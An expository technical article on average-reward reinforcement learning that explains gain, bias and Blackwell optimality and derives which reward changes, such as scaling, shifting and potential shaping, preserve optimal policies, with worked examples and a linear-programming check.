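# Which reward changes preserve optimal policies under average-reward criteria

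## Continuing tasks and the ways to rank policies in them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act from numerical rewards. The designer of a task writes a reward function, which gives a number for each action in each situation, and the agent searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible. People usually change the reward function later, by adding bonuses to speed up learning, rescaling the numbers, correcting mistakes, or replacing it with one inferred from somebody's behaviour. Only some of these changes preserve the best policies, and which ones do depends on what "as much reward as possible" means. For a task that never ends, that phrase has more than one reasonable meaning.

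Unlike a game of chess, a continuing task such as running a warehouse has no end, so the total reward may grow without limit under good and bad policies alike, and then it can't rank them. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, trace one solution to Ronald Howard, who in 1960 compared policies by their average reward per step. Discounting, which is more popular today, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. This is natural when the task determines γ, for example through an interest rate or a fixed chance 1 − γ of stopping at each step. Otherwise the designer has to make up a value for γ, and the best policy may depend on it.

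### The decision process

The standard model is the finite Markov decision process, which has finitely many states and actions. At each step the agent observes the current state s, takes an action a, collects a reward r(s, a), and moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), regardless of earlier states and actions. If the reward also depends on the next state, r(s, a) stands for its expected value. This doesn't change the criteria below, because they are all expectations.

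A stationary policy applies the same rule at every step, either deterministic (one action per state) or randomised. Yu and Heidt (2026) note in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* that the deterministic stationary policies include optimal ones for the usual expected-reward criteria, so there is little need to consider policies with memory. A stationary policy turns the decision process into a Markov chain. The entry in row s and column s′ of the chain's transition matrix P is the probability of moving from s to s′, and a vector r lists the expected reward in each state.

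Under a given policy, a state is recurrent if the agent, once there, keeps returning to it forever, and transient if the agent eventually leaves it for good. A state can be recurrent under one policy and transient under another. A recurrent class is a set of recurrent states among which the agent circulates without ever leaving. Every finite chain has at least one recurrent class.

A task is episodic if it ends and continuing if it does not. The model covers both, because a terminal state can represent the end of an episode. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines a terminal state as one that leads only to itself and gives zero reward. A policy that is certain to terminate therefore has a long-run average reward of zero, whatever reward it received before terminating, so the average is informative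 only when reward keeps arriving.

### The two-loop example

A problem with three states is enough to show how the criteria differ. In the home state, H, the agent can go left or right. Going left gives a reward of 2 and leads to A, where the only action gives 0 and leads back to H. Going right gives 0 and leads to B, where the only action gives 2 and leads back to H. Both loops take two steps and give a total reward of 2, but the left loop gives it on the first step and the right loop on the second.

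If the agent always goes left, H and A are recurrent and B is transient, since an agent that starts at B leaves it and never comes back. If the agent always goes right, H and B are recurrent and A is transient.

### Unichain, communicating and multichain problems

Much of the theory depends on whether a policy can get stuck in one part of the state space. A decision process is unichain if every stationary policy has a single recurrent class, with or without transient states. The two-loop example is unichain because every policy keeps returning to H. A process is communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second with positive probability. The two-loop example is also communicating because the agent can travel between A and B through H.

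A process is multichain if at least one stationary policy has two or more recurrent classes. For example, if there are two rooms and an agent can either stay or move in each, an agent that always stays will never leave the room it started in. This process is multichain, but it is also communicating, because a different policy would move the agent between the rooms. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that the term "multichain" can also cause confusion because some authors use it loosely for any decision process.

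Irreversible decisions cause real trouble. Yu and Heidt give the example of a robot that goes down a slope too steep for it to climb. Such a problem is multichain and isn't even weakly communicating, a condition slightly looser than communicating that also allows states that are transient under every policy.

In communicating and weakly communicating problems, the best achievable average reward is the same from every start state. Suppose staying in the first room gives a reward of 1 per step and staying in the second gives 3. Always staying averages 1 or 3 depending on the start, but the best average is 3 from both rooms, because the agent can move once and then stay. For the robot, by contrast, the best average may be lower from the bottom of the slope than from the top.

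### Gain and the limiting matrix

The gain of a policy from a start state s is its long-run average reward per step:

g(s) = limit, as T → ∞, of (1/T) × (expected total reward over the first T steps from s).

A policy is gain-optimal if it has the highest gain from every state.

It helps to separate where the agent spends its time from what it earns there. The limiting matrix P* has, in row s and column s′, the long-run fraction of time that an agent starting at s spends in s′. It is the long-run average of the matrices I, P, P², P³ and so on, and Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, give the identity that connects it to the gain:

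g = P* r.

One more step along the chain does not change the long-run fractions, so P* P = P P* = P*. In a unichain problem, all rows of P* are equal, so the gain is the same for every starting state.

The averaging in the definition of P* is necessary because the powers of P may not converge. An agent that always goes left alternates between H and A, so the powers of P alternate too, but their average converges. With the states in the order H, A, B, every row of P* is (½, ½, 0) for left and (½, 0, ½) for right. The reward vectors are (2, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 2). Multiplying P* by the reward vector gives a gain of ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 for left and ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 for right. Every random mixture of the two policies also has gain 1, since any loop takes two steps and gives a total reward of 2.

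Ties like this are common. In *Bias Optimality*, Lewis and Puterman call the gain "underselective". In their example, a warehouse manager could follow any ordering policy for any finite time, then switch to a gain-optimal one, and still have the optimal average.

### Bias

The bias of a policy from s is the expected total of reward minus gain:

h(s) = expected value of (r₀ − g) + (r₁ − g) + (r₂ − g) + …, starting from s.

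In a periodic loop this sum oscillates and has no ordinary limit, so *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) defines the bias as the long-run average of the running totals (a Cesàro limit). A policy is bias-optimal if, among the gain-optimal policies, it has the highest bias from every state.

In the two-loop example, an agent that starts at H and always goes left collects rewards of 2, 0, 2, 0, …, with a gain of 1. The rewards minus the gain are +1, −1, +1, −1, …, so the running totals are 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which average 0.5. If the agent always goes right, the differences are −1, +1, −1, +1, …, so the running totals are −1, 0, −1, 0, …, which average −0.5.

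For the other states there is a recursion. The bias from s is the excess reward of the first step plus the expected bias from wherever that step leads:

h = r − g + P h.

Under left, this gives 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 at A and 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 at B. Under right, it gives 0 − 1 − 0.5 = −1.5 at A and 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 at B.

| Start state | Bias of "left" | Bias of "right" |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0.5 | −0.5 |
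| A | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The recursion alone does not determine h, because adding a constant to every entry gives another solution. The missing condition is P* h = 0, which means that the biases average to zero when weighted by the time the agent spends in each state. It holds because P* (r − g) = 0, so multiplying any of the running totals by P* gives zero. For left, the weighted average is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × (−0.5) = 0. Under both conditions, a policy that goes left with probability q each time it is at H has bias q − 0.5 there. This is largest when q = 1, so left is the only bias-optimal stationary policy, even among randomised policies. The optimal bias is 0.5 at H, −0.5 at A and 1.5 at B.

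For larger problems there is a closed formula, which Dewanto, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning*, give along with several readings of the bias:

h = (I − P + P*)⁻¹ (I − P*) r.

The most useful of those readings is geometric. The graph of expected total reward against the number of steps T settles around a straight line with slope g and intercept h(s). From H, always going left gives totals of 2, 2, 4, 4, …, which oscillate around the line T + 0.5. Always going right gives 0, 2, 2, 4, …, which oscillate around T − 0.5. Left is ahead by 2 when T is odd and level when T is even, so its average lead is 1, which is the difference in bias.

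Dewanto and colleagues add that in a problem with a zero-reward terminal state, where the gain is 0, the bias is the expected total reward before the end. Lewis and Puterman give a similar example. In state 1, action a gives a reward of 100 and action b gives 1, and both lead to state 2, which gives 1 at every step forever. The gain is 1 either way, but the bias at state 1 is 99 with action a and 0 with action b, so a is clearly better. Lewis and Puterman warn that this example makes the idea look simpler than it is, and the two-loop example supports this. An agent that goes right there collects the same rewards, each one step later, yet the bias is lower. Lewis and Puterman describe an "implicit discounting" in the bias on recurrent states.

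### Discounted value and Blackwell optimality

The discounted value of a policy from s is

V_γ(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, starting from s,

or, for all states at once, V_γ = (I − γP)⁻¹ r. As γ approaches 1 this usually grows without limit. The gain determines how fast it grows, and the bias is what remains after subtracting that growth:

V_γ = g/(1 − γ) + h + terms that vanish as γ → 1.

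The expansion follows from the recursion for the bias, which says that r = g + h − P h. Put this into V_γ = (I − γP)⁻¹ r. Since P g = g, the g part contributes g/(1 − γ). For the rest, multiply out to check that γ(h − P h) = (I − γP)h − (1 − γ)h. Applying (I − γP)⁻¹ and dividing by γ then gives an exact formula:

V_γ = g/(1 − γ) + (1/γ) [h − (1 − γ)(I − γP)⁻¹ h].

The last term inside the brackets is a weighted average of h, P h, P² h and so on, with weights (1 − γ)γ^t that add up to one. As γ → 1, the weights spread over an ever longer time, so the average tends to P* h, which is zero. This leaves the expansion, which Dewanto and Gallagher credit in this form to a theorem in David Blackwell's 1962 paper "Discrete dynamic programming". In the paper's abstract, reproduced by Celebratio Mathematica, Blackwell describes the method as treating the undiscounted problem as a limiting case of discounted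 ones.

In the two-loop example, the extra terms are already small at γ = 0.9. From H, left is worth 2/(1 − γ²) and right is worth 2γ/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.9 these are about 10.53 and 9.47, while g/(1 − γ) + h gives 10.5 and 9.5. The difference between the two values is 2/(1 + γ), which exceeds 1 for every γ below 1 and tends to 1, the difference in bias, as γ approaches 1.

A policy is Blackwell-optimal if, with the reward function held fixed, it is optimal from every state for every discount factor γ close enough to one. How close γ must be depends on the problem. In the two-loop example, left beats right at every γ between 0 and 1, so left is Blackwell-optimal.

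Blackwell proved that such a policy always exists in a finite decision process, and *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) restates the theorem. For two fixed policies and a start state, the difference in discounted value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so it can change sign only finitely often. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fact for two-player games. Because there are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, there is some γ below 1 beyond which none of these differences changes sign. From there up to 1, the order of these policies from each state is fixed, and a policy that is optimal at one such γ is optimal at all of them.

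The expansion also explains how the criteria nest. Take a Blackwell-optimal policy with gain g and bias h, and any rival with gain g′ and bias h′. From each state, the difference in discounted value is

(g − g′)/(1 − γ) + (h − h′) + terms that vanish,

and for γ near 1 this difference cannot be negative. If g were below g′ in some state, the first term would tend to minus infinity there. So the Blackwell-optimal policy is gain-optimal. Against a rival with equal gain everywhere the first term drops out, and h cannot be below h′ in any state, so the policy is bias-optimal too. Bias-optimal policies are gain-optimal by definition.

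Neither converse holds. In the two-loop example, always going right is gain-optimal but not bias-optimal. A policy can also be bias-optimal without being Blackwell-optimal. Suppose an agent two steps from the end of an episode can take a reward of 1 now and 0 at the next step, or 0 now and 1 at the next step. Both choices have gain 0 and bias 1 at the start, so both are bias-optimal. Their discounted values are 1 and γ, so only taking the reward immediately is Blackwell-optimal. Delaying a reward once does not change the bias, but the delay in the right-hand loop recurs forever and lowers it.

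Gain and bias optimality are the first two in a sequence of criteria that Arthur Veinott set out in 1969. Allamigeon and colleagues number the criteria d = −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on. In their version, a policy meets criterion d if any amount by which a rival beats it in discounted value, divided by (1 − γ)^d, shrinks to zero as γ → 1. Criterion −1 is gain optimality and criterion 0 is bias optimality. Each criterion implies all the lower-numbered ones, and Blackwell-optimal policies are those that meet every criterion. According to Dewanto and Gallagher, Veinott showed that a policy is already Blackwell-optimal if it meets the criterion whose number equals the number of states.

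Even a small edit to the rewards can abruptly change all these optimal sets. If the payment at B rises from 2 to 2 + ε, for any positive ε, the gain of right becomes 1 + ε/2. Left is then no longer gain-optimal, and right is the only policy that is optimal under any of the three criteria. Boone and Tuynman base their study of learning on a similar example, in which one policy averages 2 and the other 2 + θ. The first policy is better when θ = 0, because the gains are equal and it has the higher bias, but any positive θ gives the second a higher gain. No statistical test on noisy data can establish that θ is exactly 0.

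### The optimality equation

One rarely finds optimal policies by listing them all. In a communicating problem, or any other in which the best gain is a single number g, the standard tool is the average-reward optimality equation. It asks for a number g and a vector h such that, for every state s,

g + h(s) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) },

where the sum runs over next states s′. Any solution has g equal to the best gain, and any policy that picks a maximising action in every state is gain-optimal.

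When the best gain depends on the start state, a second equation comes first. Yu and Heidt write the pair as follows:

g(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) g(s′),

g(s) + h(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) },

where the maximum in the second line runs only over actions that attain the maximum in the first. In words, the agent must not give away future gain, and among the actions that respect this it looks for the best mix of present reward and future bias. If g is the same everywhere the first line is empty and the pair reduces to the single equation.

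In the two-loop example, g = 1 and the optimal bias satisfy the equation. At A it becomes 1 − 0.5 = 0 + 0.5, and at B it becomes 1 + 1.5 = 2 + 0.5. At H the left-hand side is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Going left gives 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and going right gives 0 + 1.5 = 1.5, so both actions attain the maximum, even though only left is bias-optimal. The bias of right, which is lower by 1 in every state, also solves the equation. The equation is therefore a test for gain optimality, and bias optimality needs a further condition.

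Even as a test for gain optimality, attaining the maximum is sufficient but not necessary. In Lewis and Puterman's example, a policy that takes a reward of 1 instead of 100 on the way to state 2 does not attain the maximum but is still gain-optimal.

Yu and Heidt observe that solutions for the vector h can also differ by more than a constant, even in communicating problems. The two rooms are an example if staying gives a reward of 1 in both and moving gives 0. The best gain is then 1, and the equation holds whenever h(room 1) and h(room 2) differ by at most 1.

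### Three grades of "unchanged"

To say that a reward change "makes no difference" can mean at least three things, of decreasing strength.

- The change keeps values up to a common constant. From each start state, the value of every policy moves by the same amount.
- The change keeps the ranking. From each start state, whichever of two policies was better is still better, and ties remain ties.
- The change keeps the optimal set. The policies that were optimal are still optimal, and no others have joined them.

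"Value" here means whatever the criterion measures. The bias criterion compares only gain-optimal policies, and Blackwell optimality compares policies by their discounted values for all γ close enough to one.

In a problem with three loops whose gains are 3, 2 and 1, adding 5 to every reward changes the gains to 8, 7 and 6, which preserves the values up to a constant. Doubling every reward gives 6, 4 and 2, which preserves the ranking but not the values. Reducing the middle loop's gain to 0 gives 3, 0 and 1, which keeps the same loop best but reverses the order of the other two.

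For discounted reward, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) characterises exactly which reward changes preserve the ranking of policies and which preserve the set of optimal policies. Only three kinds of change, and combinations of them, preserve the ranking. One can multiply all rewards by a positive number, apply potential shaping (which assigns a number to each state, then adds the next state's discounted number to the reward and subtracts the current state's), or shift reward among an action's possible next states without changing the expected reward. Many more changes preserve the optimal set. One can choose an entirely new value function and fit rewards to it, as long as the same actions remain best in every state. Except in a problem with one state and two actions, there are always reward functions that have the same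 optimal policies but rank policies differently.

If an algorithm is guaranteed to find an optimal policy, a reward change only needs to preserve the set of optimal policies. Many learning algorithms have no such guarantee, and Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may then be prudent to preserve the entire ranking of policies. For example, an agent that settles on the second-ranked policy does worse if the reward change has moved a bad policy into second place.

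The grade a reward change earns depends on the criterion used to rank policies. In the two-loop example, suppose we move the reward on the right-hand loop from B to H, so that going right gives 2 immediately and B gives 0. Every policy keeps its gain of 1, so the change earns the strongest grade under the gain criterion. But the bias of right at H rises from −0.5 to 0.5, equal to left's, so right also becomes bias-optimal and the change fails even the weakest grade under the bias criterion.

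## Testing whether a reward change preserves gain-optimal policies

Some reward changes preserve the gain-optimal policies in every finite problem, whatever its transition probabilities. For any other change, one can test whether it preserves them in a particular problem by solving a system of linear equations or a linear program.

### Scaling, shifting and undiscounted shaping

As the three-loop example showed, multiplying every reward by a positive number c multiplies every gain by c, and adding a constant k to every reward adds k to every gain, so the order of the policies stays the same. Without discounting, a constant shift makes the total reward diverge, as *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) notes, but the average changes only by k. But in an episodic task, a bonus given at every step would encourage the agent to delay the end of the episode.

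Undiscounted shaping is less obvious. The designer picks a potential Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state, and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Over T steps, the additions come to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The sum telescopes, leaving at most the difference between the largest and smallest potentials, however large T is. Dividing by T and letting T grow sends this remainder to zero, so the policy's gain is unchanged from every start state. Dai and Walter (2019) give this proof in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* and call two reward functions Π-equivalent if every policy has the same average reward under both. The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so it also covers randomised policies and policies with memory.

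For stationary policies, the limiting matrix P* gives the same result. The expected addition to the reward in each state is PΦ − Φ, and P*(PΦ − Φ) = 0 because P*P = P*.

In the two-loop example, let Φ(B) = 3 and Φ(H) = Φ(A) = 0. The reward for going right from H becomes 0 + 3 = 3, and the reward for going back from B becomes 2 − 3 = −1. The right-hand loop still gives a total reward of 2 in two steps, so its gain is still 1. If the designer adds the 3 for reaching B but forgets to subtract it on the way back, the loop's total reward becomes 5 and its gain rises to 2.5, while the left-hand loop's gain stays at 1.

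Such mistakes happen in practice. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, each step earns −1, and each step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back then earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1, so the agent can collect reward forever without reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, the step back also loses 3, and the round trip earns −2, as it did before the bonus.

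*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives a general version of this for a bonus in a navigation task, showing that the undiscounted sum grows linearly with the number of cycles. If a bonus adds every increase in Φ to the reward and ignores every decrease, it adds half the sum of the absolute changes in Φ per cycle, because the total increase around a cycle equals the total decrease. For a cycle of L steps, the gain rises by that amount divided by L.

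The transformation predates reinforcement learning. Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues (2015), in *A Potential Reduction Algorithm for Two-person Zero-sum Mean Payoff Stochastic Games*, credit it to Tibor Gallai in 1958 and give the same telescoping proof. They study games in which one player tries to raise a long-run average payoff and the other to lower it. A decision process is the special case in which the second player never has a choice. They use the opposite sign convention, adding the current state's potential and subtracting the next state's, so their potential corresponds to −Φ. According to *The GKK Algorithm is the Fastest over Simple Mean-Payoff Games* (2021), Gallai introduced the transformation for network problems such as finding shortest paths, and researchers studying these games rediscovered it many times.

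### The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell

Most work on reward shaping in reinforcement learning starts from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). It proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward preserves the optimal policies. It also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates in full. If a bonus F(s, a, s′) does not have this form for any Φ, then there are transition probabilities and a reward function for which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it.

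The theorem's γ = 1 case does not cover shaping in continuing tasks. Klassen explains that this case assumes an absorbing state that gives no further reward and that every policy reaches with probability 1 from every start state. Every policy then has a gain of 0, so the gain criterion cannot distinguish between policies. The two-loop example does not meet the assumption because the agent never stops under any policy.

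The method of proof does carry over. In the discounted case, the proof subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the optimality equation and rearranges. The same step works on the average-reward optimality equation. If a number g and a vector h solve it for the original reward, then g and h − Φ solve it for the shaped reward, because

max over a of { r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) [Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + h(s′) − Φ(s′)] } = g + h(s) − Φ(s).

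The best gain is the same, and so are the maximising actions.

The converse concerns every possible set of transition probabilities. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that it only means no other form of bonus is guaranteed to be safe for all dynamics, although people sometimes read it as ruling out every other useful bonus. Someone with one particular problem needs to know which bonuses are safe for that problem.

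### Which changes leave every gain the same

Let d(s, a) = r′(s, a) − r(s, a) be the change in expected reward, where r′ is the new reward function. The gain is an average of the rewards, weighted by how often the agent collects each one.

A stationary occupancy μ describes such a set of weights. It gives each state-action pair a weight μ(s, a) of at least zero, the weights add up to 1, and the flow into each state equals the flow out:

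Σ μ(s, a) p(s′ | s, a) = Σ μ(s′, a) for every state s′,

where the left-hand sum runs over all pairs and the right-hand sum over the actions in s′. *Large Scale Markov Decision Processes with Changing Rewards* (2019) uses these constraints and shows how to recover a policy from μ. In each state that has some weight, the policy chooses actions in proportion to their weights. In other states it can do anything.

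For a policy π that starts at s, the weight μ(s′, a) is the long-run fraction of time spent in s′ multiplied by the probability of taking action a there, P*(s, s′) π(a | s′). These weights satisfy the flow constraints because P*P = P*. The gain is the sum of the rewards multiplied by these weights, so it is linear in μ, as *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) notes. A reward change d therefore changes the gain by Σ μ(s′, a) d(s′, a). If this sum is zero for every stationary occupancy μ, no policy's gain changes.

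The reverse also holds. Any stationary occupancy μ determines a policy, but *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) points out that a policy's chain can have more than one stationary distribution. This happens when the policy has several recurrent classes, and μ may then be a mixture of these distributions. The average of d under μ still equals an average, over start states, of the changes in the policy's gain, so it is zero if all those changes are zero. A reward change therefore leaves every gain the same if and only if it averages to zero under every stationary occupancy. In a deterministic problem, this means that the reward changes along every loop add up to zero.

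There are usually too many loops to check one by one. If every state-action pair can recur, meaning that some policy keeps using it forever, a potential replaces those checks. Every communicating problem meets this condition, because a policy that takes every action with positive probability can get from any state to any other, so it keeps returning to every state and using every action there. Other problems meet it only if they consist of communicating pieces with no passage between them.

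Under this condition, a change d that averages to zero under every stationary occupancy must have the form

d(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for some potential Φ. In other words, undiscounted shaping is the only change that leaves every gain the same. The proof takes three steps.

1. Mix the occupancies in which the various pairs recur, to get a stationary occupancy μ₀ that gives every pair positive weight.
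2. Take any vector x of numbers, positive or negative, that satisfies the flow constraints. For a small enough ε, μ₀ + εx has no negative entries, so it is a stationary occupancy once we rescale it to add up to 1. Since d averages to zero under both μ₀ and this new occupancy, Σ x(s, a) d(s, a) = 0.
3. So d is orthogonal to every solution of the flow constraints. By a standard fact of linear algebra, d must then be a weighted sum of the constraints' own coefficients. The constraint for state s′ has coefficient p(s′ | s, a) at the pair (s, a), minus 1 if s = s′. Calling the weight on that constraint Φ(s′) gives the formula.

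This is a form of linear programming duality, which pairs each constraint of one problem with a variable of another. Here each state's flow constraint is paired with a potential. In a communicating problem, the potential is unique up to a constant, which cancels in the difference between potentials.

If a pair can never recur, its reward can change without affecting any gain, even if the change doesn't fit the formula. The formula is then still sufficient but no longer necessary. "Rewards collected only in passing" covers such pairs.

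### Which changes keep the ranking of policies

Scaling, shifting and shaping all keep the ranking of policies by gain. In a communicating problem, no other change keeps the ranking of all randomised stationary policies. If r and r′ rank them in the same order, then

r′(s, a) = c r(s, a) + k + Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for some c > 0, some k and some Φ. These functions make up the reward equivalence class of r when all one can observe is how policies rank by gain.

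The derivation again starts from an occupancy μ₀ that gives every pair positive weight, and adds a small vector x that satisfies the flow constraints and whose entries sum to zero. Both μ₀ and μ₀ + x belong to policies that take every action with positive probability, and in a communicating problem such a policy has the same gain from every start state. The two gains differ by Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) under the old reward and by Σ x(s, a) r′(s, a) under the new one. If the ranking is the same, these sums always have the same sign or are both zero.

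Two linear functions with that property are positive multiples of each other, so the second sum is always c times the first. Therefore r′ − cr has the same average, k, under every stationary occupancy. Subtracting k leaves a change that averages to zero, which must be shaping. If all policies have the same gain under r, both sums are always zero and we can take c = 1.

The result depends on including randomised policies. Suppose the loops in the three-loop example, with gains of 3, 2 and 1, have equal length and share a home state. If the designer raises the middle gain to 2.5, the three deterministic policies keep their order. But an agent that picks the best and worst loops equally often has a gain of 2, which used to equal the middle loop's gain and is now below it. In a problem made of separate pieces, each piece can have its own c and k, since we only compare policies from the same start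 state.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates the discounted list from the first section: scaling, discounted shaping and redistribution among next states. Redistribution does not appear in the formula above because r(s, a) is already an expectation over next states. The discounted list omits the constant k because discounted shaping can produce it. If Φ equals −k/(1 − γ) in every state, then γΦ − Φ = k. With γ = 1, a constant potential adds nothing, so the formula needs k as a separate term.

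### Keeping one policy optimal

Often the designer only cares whether one policy is still optimal, for example because it is already in use. This is a much weaker requirement. Suppose the best gain under the new reward is the same from every start state, as it always is in a communicating problem. Then a policy π is gain-optimal under r′ if and only if there are a number g and a vector h for which

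r′(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s) ≤ g for every pair (s, a),

with equality at every pair that recurs under π.

The left-hand side is the reward after shaping with h as the potential. Shaping does not change a policy's average reward, so if no shaped reward exceeds g, no policy has a gain above g. Under π, the agent eventually uses only recurrent pairs, each with a shaped reward of exactly g, so π achieves this bound.

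For the other direction, let g and h solve the average-reward optimality equation for r′, so the inequality holds. The slack at a pair is g minus the left-hand side. The long-run average slack under π is the best gain minus the gain of π, which is zero if π is gain-optimal. Since slack is never negative, it must then be zero at every recurrent pair of π.

This argument works for any h that satisfies the inequality when g is the best gain, so a single h is enough to test every policy.

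The test can accept reward changes other than scaling, shifting and shaping. Reducing the payment at B from 2 to 1 in the two-loop example is one such change, because it lowers the gain of right to 0.5. Left is still optimal, which we can confirm with g = 1, h(H) = 0.5, h(A) = −0.5 and h(B) = 1. The shaped reward is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 for going left and 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 at A. It is 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for going right and 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 at B, both below g.

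In a deterministic problem, h(s) can be taken as the largest total of r′ − g that the agent can collect on any finite path from s, counting an empty path as zero. If g is the best gain, no loop has a positive total, so going round a loop never increases the total and the maximum is finite. The best path from s is at least as good as taking one step and then following the best path from the next state, which gives the inequality. *On Nash-solvability of finite n-person shortest path games; bi-shortest path conjecture* (2021) describes a closely related result of Gallai's, that if the costs around every cycle have a positive sum, some potential makes every cost positive.

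The inequality for decision processes with random transitions goes back at least to Alan Manne in 1960. *Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems via the Linear Programming Dual* (2019) credits him with the cost version, which gives a lower bound on the best average cost, and with turning the optimality equation into a linear program. *A Convex Programming-based Algorithm for Mean Payoff Stochastic Games with Perfect Information* (2016) uses the analogous condition in two-player games, where a potential bounds the game's value through its one-step payoffs.

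The test can reject optimal policies if the best gain is not the same everywhere. Suppose the robot on the steep slope can earn 3 per step at the top but only 1 per step at the bottom. The inequality requires g to be at least 3, but the shaped reward for staying at the bottom is 1 whatever h is. Equality is therefore impossible at that state-action pair, and the test would reject every policy, including the optimal ones. *On reachability of Markov chains* (2018) describes larger linear programs that handle such cases, based on the pair of optimality equations for multichain problems.

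### A procedure for checking a change

For a communicating problem with known transition probabilities, these results give the following procedure.

1. Write down the equation r′(s, a) = c r(s, a) + k + Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for each state-action pair, and solve the resulting linear system for c, k and Φ. If there is a solution with c > 0, the change keeps the ranking of all policies. If c = 1 is possible, every gain moves by k. If there is no solution with c > 0, the ranking of randomised policies has changed, although the optimal policies may still be the same.
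2. If step 1 fails, find the smallest g for which some h satisfies the inequality in the previous subsection. This is a linear program, and its answer is the best gain under r′. A policy is gain-optimal under r′ exactly when all of its recurrent pairs have zero slack.
3. To compare the whole optimal sets, solve the linear program for both r and r′. In each case, list the pairs that have positive weight in some stationary occupancy that gives no weight to pairs with slack. The sets of gain-optimal policies are the same exactly when the two lists are the same.

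The lists in step 3 contain the state-action pairs that recur under some gain-optimal policy. Comparing all pairs with zero slack instead would be too strict, because a pair can have zero slack without being part of any optimal loop. The program in step 2 has one variable per state, plus g, and one constraint per state-action pair. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that linear programming solves decision processes with rational parameters in polynomial time. Checking a change this way therefore takes far less computation than listing policies, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of states.

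Consider the two-loop example again, with Φ(B) = 3. Suppose the person checking sees only the old and new rewards and does not know which potential the designer used. With c = 1, the four equations are

- going left: 0 = k + Φ(A) − Φ(H)
- at A: 0 = k + Φ(H) − Φ(A)
- going right: 3 = k + Φ(B) − Φ(H)
- at B: −3 = k + Φ(H) − Φ(B)

Adding the equations for the left-hand loop gives 0 = 2k, so k = 0 and Φ(A) = Φ(H). The equation for going right gives Φ(B) = Φ(H) + 3, which also satisfies the equation at B. Setting Φ(H) = 0 recovers the designer's potential, so the change preserves every gain. Other values of c also give solutions, because all policies had the same gain under the original reward.

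Now suppose the designer forgot the charge at B. The last equation becomes 0 = k + Φ(H) − Φ(B). Adding the equations for the right-hand loop gives 3 = 2k, while the left-hand loop still requires k = 0. No other c makes the equations consistent, because both loops originally had a total reward of 2 and any c affects both equally. The linear program then gives g = 2.5, with h(H) = 0.5 and h(A) = h(B) = 0 as one solution. For the correctly shaped reward, it gives g = 1. Subtracting Φ from the original optimal bias then gives a suitable h, with values 0.5 at H, −0.5 at A and −1.5 at B.

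| State and action | Original reward | Reward with Φ(B) = 3 | Slack | Reward without the charge at B | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, left | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| H, right | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With the correct shaping, no pair has slack, so every policy is still gain-optimal. Without the charge, both pairs on the left-hand loop have slack, and always going right is the only gain-optimal stationary policy. The slack on the left-hand loop totals 3 over two steps, or 1.5 per step, which equals the difference between the gains.

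### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

The procedure uses expected rewards, so its result holds only for the transition probabilities used. Shaping doesn't have this limitation if the program computes Φ(s′) − Φ(s) from the states the agent visits, because the sum then telescopes along every path, whatever the probabilities are.

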